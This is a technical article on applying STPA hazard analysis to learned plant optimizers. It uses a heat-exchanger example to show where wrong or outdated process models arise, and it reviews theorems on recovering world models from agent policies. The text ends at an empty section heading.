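# Wrong and outdated process models in learned plant optimizers: a causal factor in STPA hazard analysis

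## What STPA means by a controller's process model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which is used to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based it on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that treats safety as a control problem. Older methods such as fault tree analysis focus mainly on parts that fail and the events that follow. An analyst using STPA looks for commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances, then for the reasons a controller might give them anyway.

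The usual introduction to STPA is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). They report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, but for evidence they refer readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops. In March 2025, SAE International published a formal standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). According to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), the standard specifies what an analysis must contain, and a companion document, SAE J3187, covers how to carry one out.

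In STPA, a controller's process model is the information it holds about the process it controls. Many of the accidents that interest STPA analysts involve no broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. When the landing legs unfolded as planned during the descent, the footpad sensors picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer. Every component met its specification, but the software now held a false value for whether the craft had landed, so it shut down the descent engines about 40 meters above the ground. The literature calls the contents of a process model "beliefs," which doesn't imply that the controller has a mind, since the lander's belief was a value in memory.

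The same kind of error can occur in a newer kind of controller, a neural network trained on an industrial plant's records to choose targets for the plant's ordinary control loops. Nobody wrote down this controller's process model, so it is harder to determine what it contains.

### Where a learned optimizer sits in a plant

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations are controlled in layers. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), distinguishes four. The lowest layer consists of field devices, such as sensors, transmitters and valves. Above it are the regulatory loops, which usually run in a network of industrial computers called the distributed control system. Each loop compares one measured variable, such as temperature, with a target value called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or pump to reduce the difference,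 called the error. Most loops use the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule, which computes the correction from the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

Each regulatory loop controls only its own variable. The next layer up, which AIChE calls advanced process control, considers how the variables of a whole unit affect each other, and a production layer above that coordinates the units. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the main benefit of PID loops is technical, and a significant economic gain usually requires advanced control that optimizes their setpoints. The most successful technique has been model predictive control. A computer uses a model of the plant to compare possible sequences of moves, applies the first move of the best sequence, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. In petrochemical plants,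 engineers often add real-time optimization, which uses a large physical model of the plant to calculate the most profitable steady operating point.

Engineers keep the safety instrumented system separate from the control system so that a control fault does not also disable the protection. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and often valves, and it shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Operators watch both systems from a control room, where they can change setpoints by hand or switch off the upper control layers.

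A learned supervisory optimizer is a trained model that chooses setpoints for a plant's control loops. It reads the plant's measurements and either writes setpoints to the loops beneath it or recommends them to an operator. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance led by the American and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), gives examples of AI at each level of a plant. At the supervisory levels, the AI in these examples alerts operators, predicts maintenance needs or advises on decisions. An optimizer that writes its own setpoints goes beyond these examples, but it still does not move valves directly. The loops below carry out its setpoints, so a loop that accurately holds a dangerous setpoint is working as designed.

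### The four steps of STPA

An analysis begins with the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, damage, pollution and lost production. The analyst then derives the hazards from these losses. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Their industrial example is a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from people, because the plant's designers can influence the release but not the wind. In their main worked example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, the relevant hazard is that the aircraft decelerates too little after landing. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense, because it names a component and a possible cause.

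In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downward and feedback runs upward. In the brake example, the flight crew sit above a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, which sits above the hydraulic brakes. The analyst decides what feedback to include by working out what information each controller needs to meet its responsibilities. The brake unit must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect one. The diagram of a plant would show operators above the optimizer, the optimizer above the regulatory loops, and the safety system as a separate controller acting on the same equipment. If the optimizer only gives advice, the setpoint comes from the operator, so the analyst must examine the operator's beliefs as well as the optimizer's model.

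The third step produces the unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways this can happen:

- the controller does not give a command that safety requires;
- it gives a command that causes a hazard;
- it gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

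For commands with a numerical value, such as setpoints, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask also whether the value could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Because STPA is a worst-case method, they do not allow analysts to exclude an unsafe command on the grounds that a safeguard should catch its effects. An analyst studying a plant must therefore list the optimizer's unsafe setpoints even if the plant has a safety instrumented system.

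The last step of STPA is to identify loss scenarios, which describe the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or to a hazard. In some scenarios, the controller gives a good command that never takes effect, for instance because an actuator jams. In the others, the controller gives an unsafe command. This can happen because its hardware fails, another controller sends it an unsafe instruction, its control algorithm (the rule that turns beliefs and inputs into commands) is inadequate, or the algorithm is sound but the process model is wrong.

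### How a process model goes wrong

In Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book-length account of STAMP, the process model of a human or software controller contains the required relationships among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. A simple thermostat needs little more than the room temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes the temperature, while air traffic control needs a far more complex model. Leveson attributes most accidents in which sound components interact badly, such as the loss of Mars Polar Lander, to a mismatch between the process model and the actual process.

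The brake unit shows how a mismatch arises. The unsafe control action is that the automatic brake function gives no Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it. Leveson and Thomas work backward from this action to one possible cause, which is that the unit's process model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped. The unit infers this from wheel speed, which can momentarily read zero during anti-skid braking while the aircraft is still moving fast down the runway. It then sends no command, and the aircraft decelerates too little. The sensor works correctly, but the unit wrongly infers from the stopped wheels that the aircraft has stopped, an inference that is nearly always right.

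Leveson and Thomas give four causes of an inadequate process model. The table lists them alongside events in the brake unit and, for comparison, ordinary events in a process plant.

| Cause | In the brake unit | In a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| The controller receives incorrect feedback | A faulty sensor reports the wrong wheel speed | A drifting thermocouple reads five degrees low |
| It receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it | Wheel speed touches zero in anti-skid braking, and the unit registers a stopped aircraft | A meter correctly shows no flow because operators have opened a bypass, and the optimizer treats the unit as shut down |
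| Feedback arrives late or not at all | Signal filtering delays the wheel speed | A laboratory result describes product made hours ago |
| The necessary feedback does not exist | No signal confirms that an earlier Brake command took effect | No instrument measures the fouling inside a heat exchanger |

The handbook does not draw a consistent boundary between process model and control algorithm. Its main text classifies the untested assumption that an earlier command worked as a flaw in the algorithm, but an appendix classifies it as a flaw in how the controller updates its process model. For hand-written software, the inconsistency mostly affects the label an analyst gives the flaw. It becomes a real difficulty when a single set of network weights acts as both process model and control algorithm.

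Leveson and Thomas also insist that the analyst ask why a process model was flawed, because nobody can design a safeguard from the label "flawed process model" alone. In a second brake scenario, the unit treats the aircraft as still in flight because no touchdown signal arrived. The analyst then has to find out why the signal was missing. Possible causes include wheels hydroplaning on a wet runway, conflicting indications during a crosswind landing, and a failed switch, each of which would need a different fix.

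### The true condition and the false belief

The context of an unsafe control action must state what is actually true of the system. A controller's false belief is a cause and belongs in the loss scenario, though beginners often put it in the context. Leveson and Thomas accept "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during normal takeoff" (BSCU is the brake unit). They reject a version in which the unit brakes because it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing.

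An unsafe control action should not mention what the controller believes. Braking during takeoff is dangerous whatever the cause, and an analyst who writes one false belief into the unsafe action stops looking for other false beliefs or for a hardware fault. Analysts also invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint, such as "the unit must not brake during a normal takeoff," which engineers can test against the aircraft. Inverting the faulty version gives "the unit must not brake when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing," which the unit cannot follow because it cannot detect that its belief is false. The rule matters even more with a learned optimizer, because a constraint such as "do not raise the steam setpoint while the outlet is at its temperature limit" can be checked against plant measurements without knowing what goes on inside the network.

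### State beliefs and response beliefs

Most of the handbook's examples concern a present condition, such as being on the ground or in the air, or moving or stopped. But Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to consider beliefs about past states and earlier actions, what the equipment can do, how it behaves dynamically, and what it will do next. Their list also includes beliefs about other controllers, actuators and sensors. They count even the tuning terms of a PID loop as beliefs about dynamics.

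Two labels that are not standard STPA terms help sort these. A *state belief* is the controller's belief about the plant's present condition, and a *response belief* is its belief about how the plant will respond to a command. The distinction follows Leveson's separation of current values from the ways a process can change state, and Thomas likewise asks that a controller have a model of "the system state and how it can change." A prediction usually uses both beliefs, since it starts from a present condition and applies a response to it.

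In this example with invented figures, a heat exchanger warms a liquid with steam, and the outlet temperature must stay below 150 °C. The optimizer's state belief is that the outlet is at 140 °C. Its response belief is that each extra tonne of steam per hour eventually raises the outlet temperature by 4 °C, a ratio control engineers call the gain. The optimizer raises the steam setpoint by two tonnes per hour and predicts that the outlet will settle at 148 °C.

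Suppose the thermometer reads five degrees low. The outlet was really at 145 °C, and it settles at 153 °C. Suppose instead that the thermometer is right, but all the model's training data came from operation at full flow and the liquid is now flowing at two-thirds of that rate. The same steam heats less liquid, so each tonne adds 6 °C and the outlet settles at 152 °C. The unsafe control action is the same in both cases: the optimizer raises the steam setpoint by two tonnes per hour when that much steam will take the outlet over its limit. The two cases need different repairs, though. A second thermometer would expose the wrong state belief but not the wrong response belief, because in the second case every reading the optimizer received before it acted was correct.

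The handbook's four causes explain wrong state beliefs much better than wrong response beliefs. All four concern feedback, the information that reaches a controller while it runs and is used to correct its state beliefs. A trained model's response beliefs may come entirely from data gathered before it went into service. Leveson allows for this in the earlier book, where the first explanation listed is that the process model designed into a system "may be wrong from the beginning." *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) also allows for it in a newer procedure for writing scenarios. Besides beliefs that a controller updates wrongly, too late or not at all, the procedure lists the default belief, which the controller holds before any feedback arrives.

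Conventional software can also have a wrong process model. A typing error in a data tape caused the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. The flight computer used the tape to work out its steering instructions, and Leveson treats the tape's contents as part of the software's process model. The error was there before launch, and it remained because nobody tested the software with the real tape, as each group of developers thought another was doing so.

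## Where a learned optimizer keeps its beliefs about the plant

The typing error that destroyed the Milstar satellite was a wrong value in a file, and anyone who compared the file with the intended values could have found it. A neural network also stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, which are multipliers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. But a network may have millions of weights, and no single one means "degrees per tonne of steam." Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that every controller needs a model of its process, and that a model embedded in control logic must contain the same type of information as one in an operator's head. If so, a learned optimizer has beliefs about the plant too, and the analyst has to work out where to look for them.

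### Weights, inputs and design choices

A learned optimizer's beliefs about the plant are stored in three places. The weights hold most of its beliefs about how the plant responds, and they change only when someone retrains the network. The current inputs and any memory the network keeps of recent readings hold its beliefs about the plant's state, and these change every time the optimizer runs. The rest are in the designers' choices: which measurements to feed in, which limits to enforce, how far a setpoint may move, and what to reward.

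Design choices are the easiest of the three to read, but they don't look like beliefs. In the earlier heat exchanger example, each extra tonne of steam per hour raises the outlet temperature by 4 °C at full flow and by 6 °C at two-thirds flow. If the designers let the optimizer raise the steam flow by at most two tonnes per hour in one step, the outlet temperature can rise by up to 8 °C at full flow and 12 °C at two-thirds flow, so whoever judged that limit safe was relying on a particular gain. Similarly, if the list of constraints includes the outlet temperature but not the tube wall temperature, the optimizer operates as if the walls can't overheat while the outlet is within its limit.

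It is less clear whether the reward holds beliefs about the plant. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to maximize a score called the reward. In *RL-STPA*, which adapts STPA to such networks, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) write that the reward implicitly defines all the objectives, including safety. An objective is not a belief, and Leveson lists the goal and the model as separate conditions for control. But engineers must compute the reward from something they can measure. If they penalize outlet readings above 150 °C, they are assuming that the thermometer sits where the liquid is hottest.

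An analyst cannot find all of this in operating logs alone. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that the root causes of machine-learning failures in general can lie in the model's architecture, training or data collection, and that they cannot be fully detected by watching failures in operation. The analyst therefore needs the optimizer's configuration files and training records as well as its command history.

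### Four designs

How much the analyst can learn about the weights depends mainly on what the network predicts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes a forward dynamics model, which predicts the consequences of an action, from a policy, which predicts the action to take. In a plant optimizer, a dynamics model computes the next readings from the current readings and a setpoint, while a policy computes the setpoint from the current readings. An analyst can try different setpoints in a dynamics model and see what readings it predicts, but a policy outputs no predicted readings to inspect.

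**A learned dynamics model with a search.** The network predicts how the readings will change after a candidate setpoint, and a separate program tries many candidates and picks the cheapest one that stays within the limits. This is model predictive control with a trained network in place of the engineers' equations. The state belief is in the current readings, and the response belief is in the weights. To test the response belief, the analyst holds the readings fixed, raises the steam setpoint by one tonne and notes how far the predicted outlet temperature rises, then repeats the test at other flow rates. If the predicted rise is 4 °C at every flow rate, the belief is false, because the real rise depends on flow. The analyst can also log each prediction and compare it with the readings that followed.

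Some of these networks predict changes in a learned summary of recent history rather than the readings themselves, and Zhu does not assume that the summary's components correspond one-to-one to the true state. The analyst then needs some way to translate the summary back into temperatures and pressures. The search also makes the model's errors matter more than their average size would suggest. A program that compares a thousand candidates will pick the one with the best prediction, and sometimes that prediction is the best because the model is wrong about that candidate.

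**A network that predicts cost and constraint outcomes.** For each candidate setpoint, this network estimates a few summary figures, such as energy use over the next hour and average outlet temperature, without predicting the intermediate readings. State beliefs are again in the inputs and response beliefs in the weights. The analyst can plot predicted cost and temperature against the setpoint, which is often enough to spot a wrong gain. But the network models only the quantities it predicts. An outlet temperature that averages 147 °C over an hour may stay at 153 °C for ten minutes, and a network trained on hourly averages has no output that could show that peak.

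A policy maps readings directly to a setpoint. Its beliefs about the plant's current state are still in its inputs and memory, and the analyst can still see how the setpoint changes when a reading changes. But its weights mix whatever it has learned about how the plant responds with what it has learned about which outcomes to prefer.

The training method gives some clues. In behavior cloning, engineers train a policy to copy operators by raising the probability it gives to their recorded actions. Zhu notes that a policy trained on several people's actions may reflect a mixture of their habits. If the day shift backs off the steam early and the night shift runs close to the limit, the policy's implied model of the exchanger may match neither shift's. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. Engineers who keep the critic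 after training can also inspect its estimates, though these forecast reward rather than temperature.

**A fast network that imitates a physics simulator.** A detailed simulator may be too slow to run thousands of times an hour, so engineers run it in advance and train a network to reproduce its results. The network then serves as the dynamics model or the outcome predictor in one of the designs above. Its response beliefs come from the simulator's equations and the values someone entered into them, such as how readily heat passes through the tube walls. These beliefs are the easiest to trace because the analyst can look up each value and ask when someone last measured it.

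It also means that the network must be compared with the simulator, and the simulator with the plant. Accuracy figures from training cover only the first comparison. A network can match the simulator to a tenth of a degree even when both model an exchanger as having clean tubes and the real one has been fouling for a year.

### What a missing input implies

In all four designs, a variable that the designers leave out becomes an assumption that the variable does not matter. The exchanger shows how this comes about. Suppose the plant history includes both flow rates, with nine-tenths of the steam changes made at full flow and one-tenth at two-thirds flow, all of the same size. Suppose also that the designers did not include the flow meter among the inputs. A simple model that minimizes its squared error cannot tell the two situations apart, so it settles on the average gain:

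0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 °C per tonne.

From 140 °C at the lower flow, this model predicts that two more tonnes will raise the outlet to 148.4 °C. The outlet actually reaches 152 °C. The training data contained the correct response for low flow, but without the meter the model could not use it.

In practice the assumption is often narrower, because other inputs may carry the same information. For example, if the pump's electrical current rises and falls with the flow, the network can learn the effect of flow through the current. It will then predict well as long as the relationship between current and flow stays the same, but replacing the pump could change that relationship.

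An analyst can use STPA to find such gaps. Leveson and Thomas start from a controller's responsibilities and work out which inputs it needs, as with the brake unit and its wheel speeds. A team that builds an optimizer from whatever tags the plant history contains starts from the available data instead. The analyst can derive the required inputs independently and compare them with the network's actual inputs. Each required variable missing from the network's inputs reflects an assumption that somebody should write down and defend.

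Writing the assumption down matters because the people who later change the plant may not know it exists. Leveson gives the example of pacemakers, whose designers assumed patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began to use the devices in children, and the hazard analysis no longer held. She says that updating control algorithms effectively requires a retrievable record of the assumptions behind the analysis.

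### Stale weights as algorithm or as model

Suppose the optimizer was right when it went into service, but the plant has since changed. The STPA literature supports two answers about where the analyst should place the cause.

One option is to treat stale weights as a flaw in the control algorithm, and a literal reading of both Leveson and Thomas and Leveson's earlier book supports this. Leveson and Thomas's list of control algorithm flaws includes an algorithm that "becomes inadequate over time due to changes or degradation." Leveson's earlier book also says that the process may change and leave the algorithm unsafe. One of her examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept its inertial reference software. Her summary of how process models go wrong mentions models that were incorrect from the start, bad or missing feedback, inaccurate measurements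 and time lags, but not a change in the plant's dynamics.

Yet the Ariane software failed because the rocket violated an assumption in the code, and an assumption about how a rocket flies is hard to distinguish from a belief about how it flies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in the controlled process as a reason for an inadequate algorithm, but it also lists distribution shift in that process (a change from the conditions in the training data) as a reason for a flawed process model.

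The best argument for calling stale weights a wrong process model comes from a footnote about PID loops in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They write that the proportional, integral and derivative terms "represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process." They warn that if those beliefs are wrong, the loop may become unstable and its control algorithm may issue unsafe commands. Although the three terms appear inside the control formula, Leveson and Thomas treat them as the process model and the formula as the algorithm.

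Weights, like tuning terms, are numbers that somebody fixed in advance to suit a particular plant, and they don't change when the plant does. So the footnote supports the idea that a network's weights can contain beliefs nobody wrote down as beliefs. It helps much less in finding out what those beliefs are, as even a very simple controller shows.

Suppose a controller adds *k* tonnes of steam for every degree that the outlet is below its target. A designer who believes the gain is *g* degrees per tonne, and who wants each move to close a fraction *f* of the gap, will choose *k* = *f*/*g*. This gives *k* = 0.125 both for a gain of 4 with a fraction of one-half and for a gain of 6 with a fraction of three-quarters. Someone who finds only this value in the controller can't tell whether the designer was cautious and believed in the lower gain or was bolder and believed in the higher one. The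 linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that Zhu describes, has the same ambiguity because its feedback gain depends on both the assumed dynamics and the penalties the designer puts on error and effort.

An engineer can usually resolve the ambiguity in a PID loop by looking up the tuning method and the plant test behind it. A policy network has the same ambiguity across a very large number of weights, with no tuning sheet to consult. Theorists have studied how much of a model can be recovered from a policy in principle, but the analyst can run a simpler test. If the flow reading falls to two-thirds of its original value, a policy that accounts for flow should cut a two-tonne move to about 1.3 tonnes, which gives the same 8 °C rise. If the move stays at two tonnes, the policy is not adjusting for flow, whatever its weights contain.

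The footnote is hardly necessary for the other three designs because their networks predict outcomes. The analyst can therefore measure the gain directly, and a false prediction is a wrong process model in the ordinary sense.

### Beliefs that feedback does not reach

The handbook's four causes of an inadequate process model all concern feedback, so they fit a controller that revises its beliefs as information arrives. A network with frozen weights (one that doesn't train while it runs) revises its state beliefs this way, but usually not its response beliefs.

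After the optimizer's mistake at low flow, the thermometer correctly shows 152 °C instead of the predicted 148 °C. The new reading replaces the old one, so the state belief is accurate again. The 4 °C discrepancy is evidence that the gain is wrong, but no part of the network uses it, so the optimizer will make the same move the next time the outlet is at 140 °C and the flow is low. Many predictive controllers do add their latest error to later forecasts, but this shifts the forecast up or down without changing its slope, so the optimizer still uses a gain of 4 °C per tonne.

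The optimizer has no way to change the gain in response to prediction errors. An analyst could classify this as "feedback ignored," since the handbook includes the case of a controller that ignores correct feedback because it lacks a process model with the conditions needed to update. That label is accurate, but it can mislead readers into thinking that better feedback handling would fix the problem.

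Some networks can update their belief about the plant even though their weights are frozen. Zhu points out that past transitions can help identify unknown dynamics, even when the controller can observe the present state completely. If an optimizer receives the last several hours of steam changes and the temperature changes that followed, it can in principle work out that the exchanger is now responding by 6 °C per tonne. Its belief about the gain is then in its memory, and its weights hold the procedure for estimating it. This can work only if the training data included exchangers, or periods, with different gains. Keeping the belief in memory also makes restarts a hazard. The handbook describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system that starts up with values suited to the ground. Pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong. Similarly, an optimizer loses its recent history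 when it restarts and falls back on whatever gain was typical in training.

Otherwise, the response beliefs change when people change them. An appendix to the handbook warns that outsiders may alter a controller's algorithm or internal models without the operator's knowledge, as when aircraft software arrives over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. Retraining is one such change. The control structure should therefore include the engineers who retrain the optimizer, the prediction errors they see and their authority to withdraw it. These engineers are controllers too, and one of their unsafe control actions is leaving the optimizer in service after the exchanger's gain has changed.

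### Whether a policy has a process model

Barrett and colleagues hold that an AI controller has a process model, as a human controller does. They define it as what the AI has learned about the behavior of the process during training, including any later fine-tuning. But they do not apply this definition, because their paper is about human controllers of systems that contain AI and explicitly excludes automated AI controllers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies hazard analysis to AI systems, also keeps the standard division of a controller into a control algorithm and a process model.

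Senczyszyn and colleagues disagree, at least about networks that go directly from observations to actions, which they say "cannot be decomposed into control elements." The control logic is spread across the network, so it is hard to isolate the decision behind any one command, and they say a naive analysis would have to consider every combination of state and action at once. Instead, they divide the task into phases and look for loss scenarios by experiment. They find statistical correlations between conditions and unsafe behavior, but concede that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

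Barrett and colleagues describe what a process model is, while Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that an analyst can't usefully extract one, so they could both be right about the same policy. STPA has also long assigned process models to people, though analysts can't inspect those directly either. The handbook combines a human's decision-making and mental-model updating into one component, on the grounds that separating them would lose important interactions. But an analyst can interview an operator, and the handbook assumes that automation is easier to check than a human mind, which isn't true of a policy network.

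The objection also applies only to policies, since a dynamics model with a separate search program is already divided into a model and an algorithm. Even a policy has an input list, action limits and a reward that anyone can read. The policy is also only one part of the plant's control structure, and an analyst can examine the regulatory loops, operators and safety system in the usual way. It seems reasonable to keep the process model as a category for policies, provided the analyst describes behavior (for example, "the optimizer acts as if the gain did not depend on flow") and doesn't claim to have found that belief in the weights.

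### What the choice does to the requirements

The label matters because different labels lead the analyst to write different kinds of requirements. The table shows three ways to write up the exchanger scenario, using invented limits.

| How the analyst files the cause | The cause as written | The requirement that tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate control algorithm | The optimizer's rule no longer suits the plant | Engineers must review and retest the optimizer after any change to the exchanger or its normal flow |
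| Wrong process model | The optimizer predicts 4 °C per tonne when the true figure is 6 °C | The optimizer must receive the flow reading, and a monitor must suspend it when the outlet rises more than 5 °C per tonne |
| No decomposition of the policy | Unsafe moves become common at low flow | The optimizer may run only above 90% of full flow, and engineers must add low-flow conditions to its training |

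The first requirement depends on someone noticing that the plant has changed, which works for a new pump but much less well for tubes that foul over months.

Once the analyst names the false belief, the monitor can check it against a measurement. Naming it also shows that the monitor would catch a two-tonne move too late, after the outlet had already reached 152 °C. The designers would have to limit moves to one tonne so that the monitor could stop the optimizer at 146 °C. An analyst who had written only "inadequate algorithm" would have had no particular reason to work this out.

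The last row follows the two kinds of output that Senczyszyn and colleagues produce, which are limits on where the network may operate and changes to its training. A flow limit works whatever is inside the network, and ordinary plant logic can enforce it. But somebody must already suspect that flow matters, because testers learn from experiments only the effects of the conditions they thought to vary. Deriving the optimizer's inputs from its responsibilities is one way to arrive at such suspicions, so asking what the optimizer would need to know is useful even to an analyst who doubts that policies have process models.

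If a design predicts outcomes, it makes sense to file stale weights as a wrong process model, since the predictions can be checked against the plant. For a policy, the analyst should list the operating limits first and record the suspected belief beside them as the reason for choosing those limits. In both cases, the analyst should record which physical change made the weights wrong, since the maintenance department can measure a change such as fouled tubes.

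## Theorems and experiments on whether a policy contains a model of its environment

An analyst who writes "the optimizer acts as if the gain did not depend on flow" is attributing a model of the plant to a network that may not have been trained to predict anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's policy must contain such a model if the agent (a program that chooses actions) can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Anyone who can query such a policy can estimate how the agent's environment responds to each action.

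The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. Each action taken in a state has a probability, *P*, of leading to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues call a full set of these transition probabilities a world model, which corresponds closely to a response belief.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The theorem describes an agent's competence with two numbers. The goal depth, *n*, is the largest number of sequential sub-goals the agent can handle in one goal. The failure rate, *d*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *d*) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy reaches a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

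The error in each recovered probability is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

For *P* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.45 at *n* = 2, which is almost useless, and about 0.06 at *n* = 50. Depth can make up for unreliability, since the bound would also be about 0.06 for an agent with *d* = 0.9 that could handle goals of depth 500.

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose that when the heat exchanger's outlet is at 140 °C, adding a tonne of steam raises it to 144 °C nine times in ten. The analyst picks a number *r* and sets a goal for ten trials of this action, with the outlet returned to 140 °C after each. The outlet must reach 144 °C either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each alternative also requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen.

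The analyst repeats the question with *r* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" up to *r* = 8, because nine or ten successes are more likely than eight or fewer. At *r* = 9 it switches to "at most *r*." The switch comes at the median number of successes, here nine out of ten, so the analyst estimates *P* as 0.9. A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point (with *d* = 0.5 it could wait until *r* = 10), so the error grows with *d*. The procedure needs only the policy's choices, so the analyst never has to run the plant.

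Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, and longer records produced more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of the agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method tolerates uneven competence, at least in a very small environment.

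Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a true probability of 0.01, an agent with *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 50 allows an error of up to 0.02, so the recovered value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. Reducing the error to half the true value would take goals of depth about 880. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can satisfy their conditions without having learned some low-probability transitions. Those may well include the ones a hazard analysis is meant to find.

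### Agents that look one step ahead

At *n* = 1 the denominator of the bound is zero, so the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues covered this case in a second theorem. They proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must meet immediately after its first action, no procedure can recover even loose bounds on the transition probabilities from its policy.

The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It picks the first of two actions whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices are perfect in both environments, so an observer can't tell from them which one it is in.

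### Random choices and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one-half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal can achieve half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about its environment. The error bound is also looser. For *P* = 0.9, *d* = 0.1 and 50 trials, which Cifuentes counts as a depth of 101, it is about 0.085, compared with 0.045 from the original formula at the same depth.

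The new version assumes less about which goals the agent can handle. Cifuentes showed that a deterministic agent reveals its model even if it can handle only goals with two alternative sequences each, whereas the original proof used goals with a very large number of alternatives.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent also has unlimited time, so after the first move, acting at random is as good as anything else. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely to come true. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden environment.

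### How well the theorems fit a plant optimizer

A typical plant optimizer has one objective, such as minimum energy cost within a list of limits. It takes no goal as an input, so the analyst cannot test it with an either-or question, but the analyst does have the objective. Richens and colleagues describe environment, goal and policy as related so that any two help determine the third. The simple steam controller's one number fitted a gain of either 4 or 6 °C per tonne, and a design note specifying that each move should close half the gap would identify the gain as 4. The optimizer's reward function and design notes are therefore evidence about its response beliefs.

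An agent's behavior on one objective seldom shows whether a large network contains a model of its environment, and Richens and colleagues found that they needed its behavior on several goals to recover the full model. Some plant optimizers accept energy prices or temperature limits as inputs, so an analyst can vary these and observe how the setpoint changes. This is a limited version of the same method, and nobody has proved an error bound for it.

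An optimizer that picks whichever setpoint is cheapest over the next hour is close to the one-step agents of the second theorem. Its policy can still be informative, because an analyst of a real plant knows some physics that the theorem leaves out. Suppose the outlet is at 140 °C, the limit is 150 °C, and the policy always makes the largest whole-tonne steam move that it can make safely. If it chooses two tonnes, an analyst who assumes that temperature rises in proportion to steam can infer that the policy is acting on a gain between about 3.3 and 5 °C per tonne. This range excludes 6 °C per tonne, the true gain at low flow.

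Two other assumptions are harder for a plant to meet. The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, but no sequence of setpoints will restore a ruptured tube. It also requires constant transition probabilities, but a plant's change over time. The recovery procedure can't detect this change because it queries only the policy. A frozen policy responds to the same queries in the same way before and after the tubes foul, so a model recovered after fouling may describe the exchanger as it was during training.

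STPA also mostly concerns false beliefs, whereas the first theorem applies to agents that succeed, so the models recovered from them are accurate. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for agents that may be wrong. It assumes that the agent is nearly optimal under its own model, and it recovers that model, true or false. In the steam example, a policy that wrongly modeled the chance of reaching 144 °C as one-half would switch at *r* = 5 instead of *r* = 9. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, so it can't be used to show that a policy has one.

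So an analyst can't infer from an optimizer's record of saving energy that it has an accurate process model. The second theorem also doesn't show that a one-step optimizer has no model, since its weights may contain more information than its task requires it to reveal. The theorems are more useful when a vendor claims that a policy can pursue almost any sequence of targets in a plant. That claim implies that the policy has learned the plant's dynamics, so the analyst can ask what data it learned them from. Even then, Richens and colleagues caution that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

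### Older claims about regulators and models

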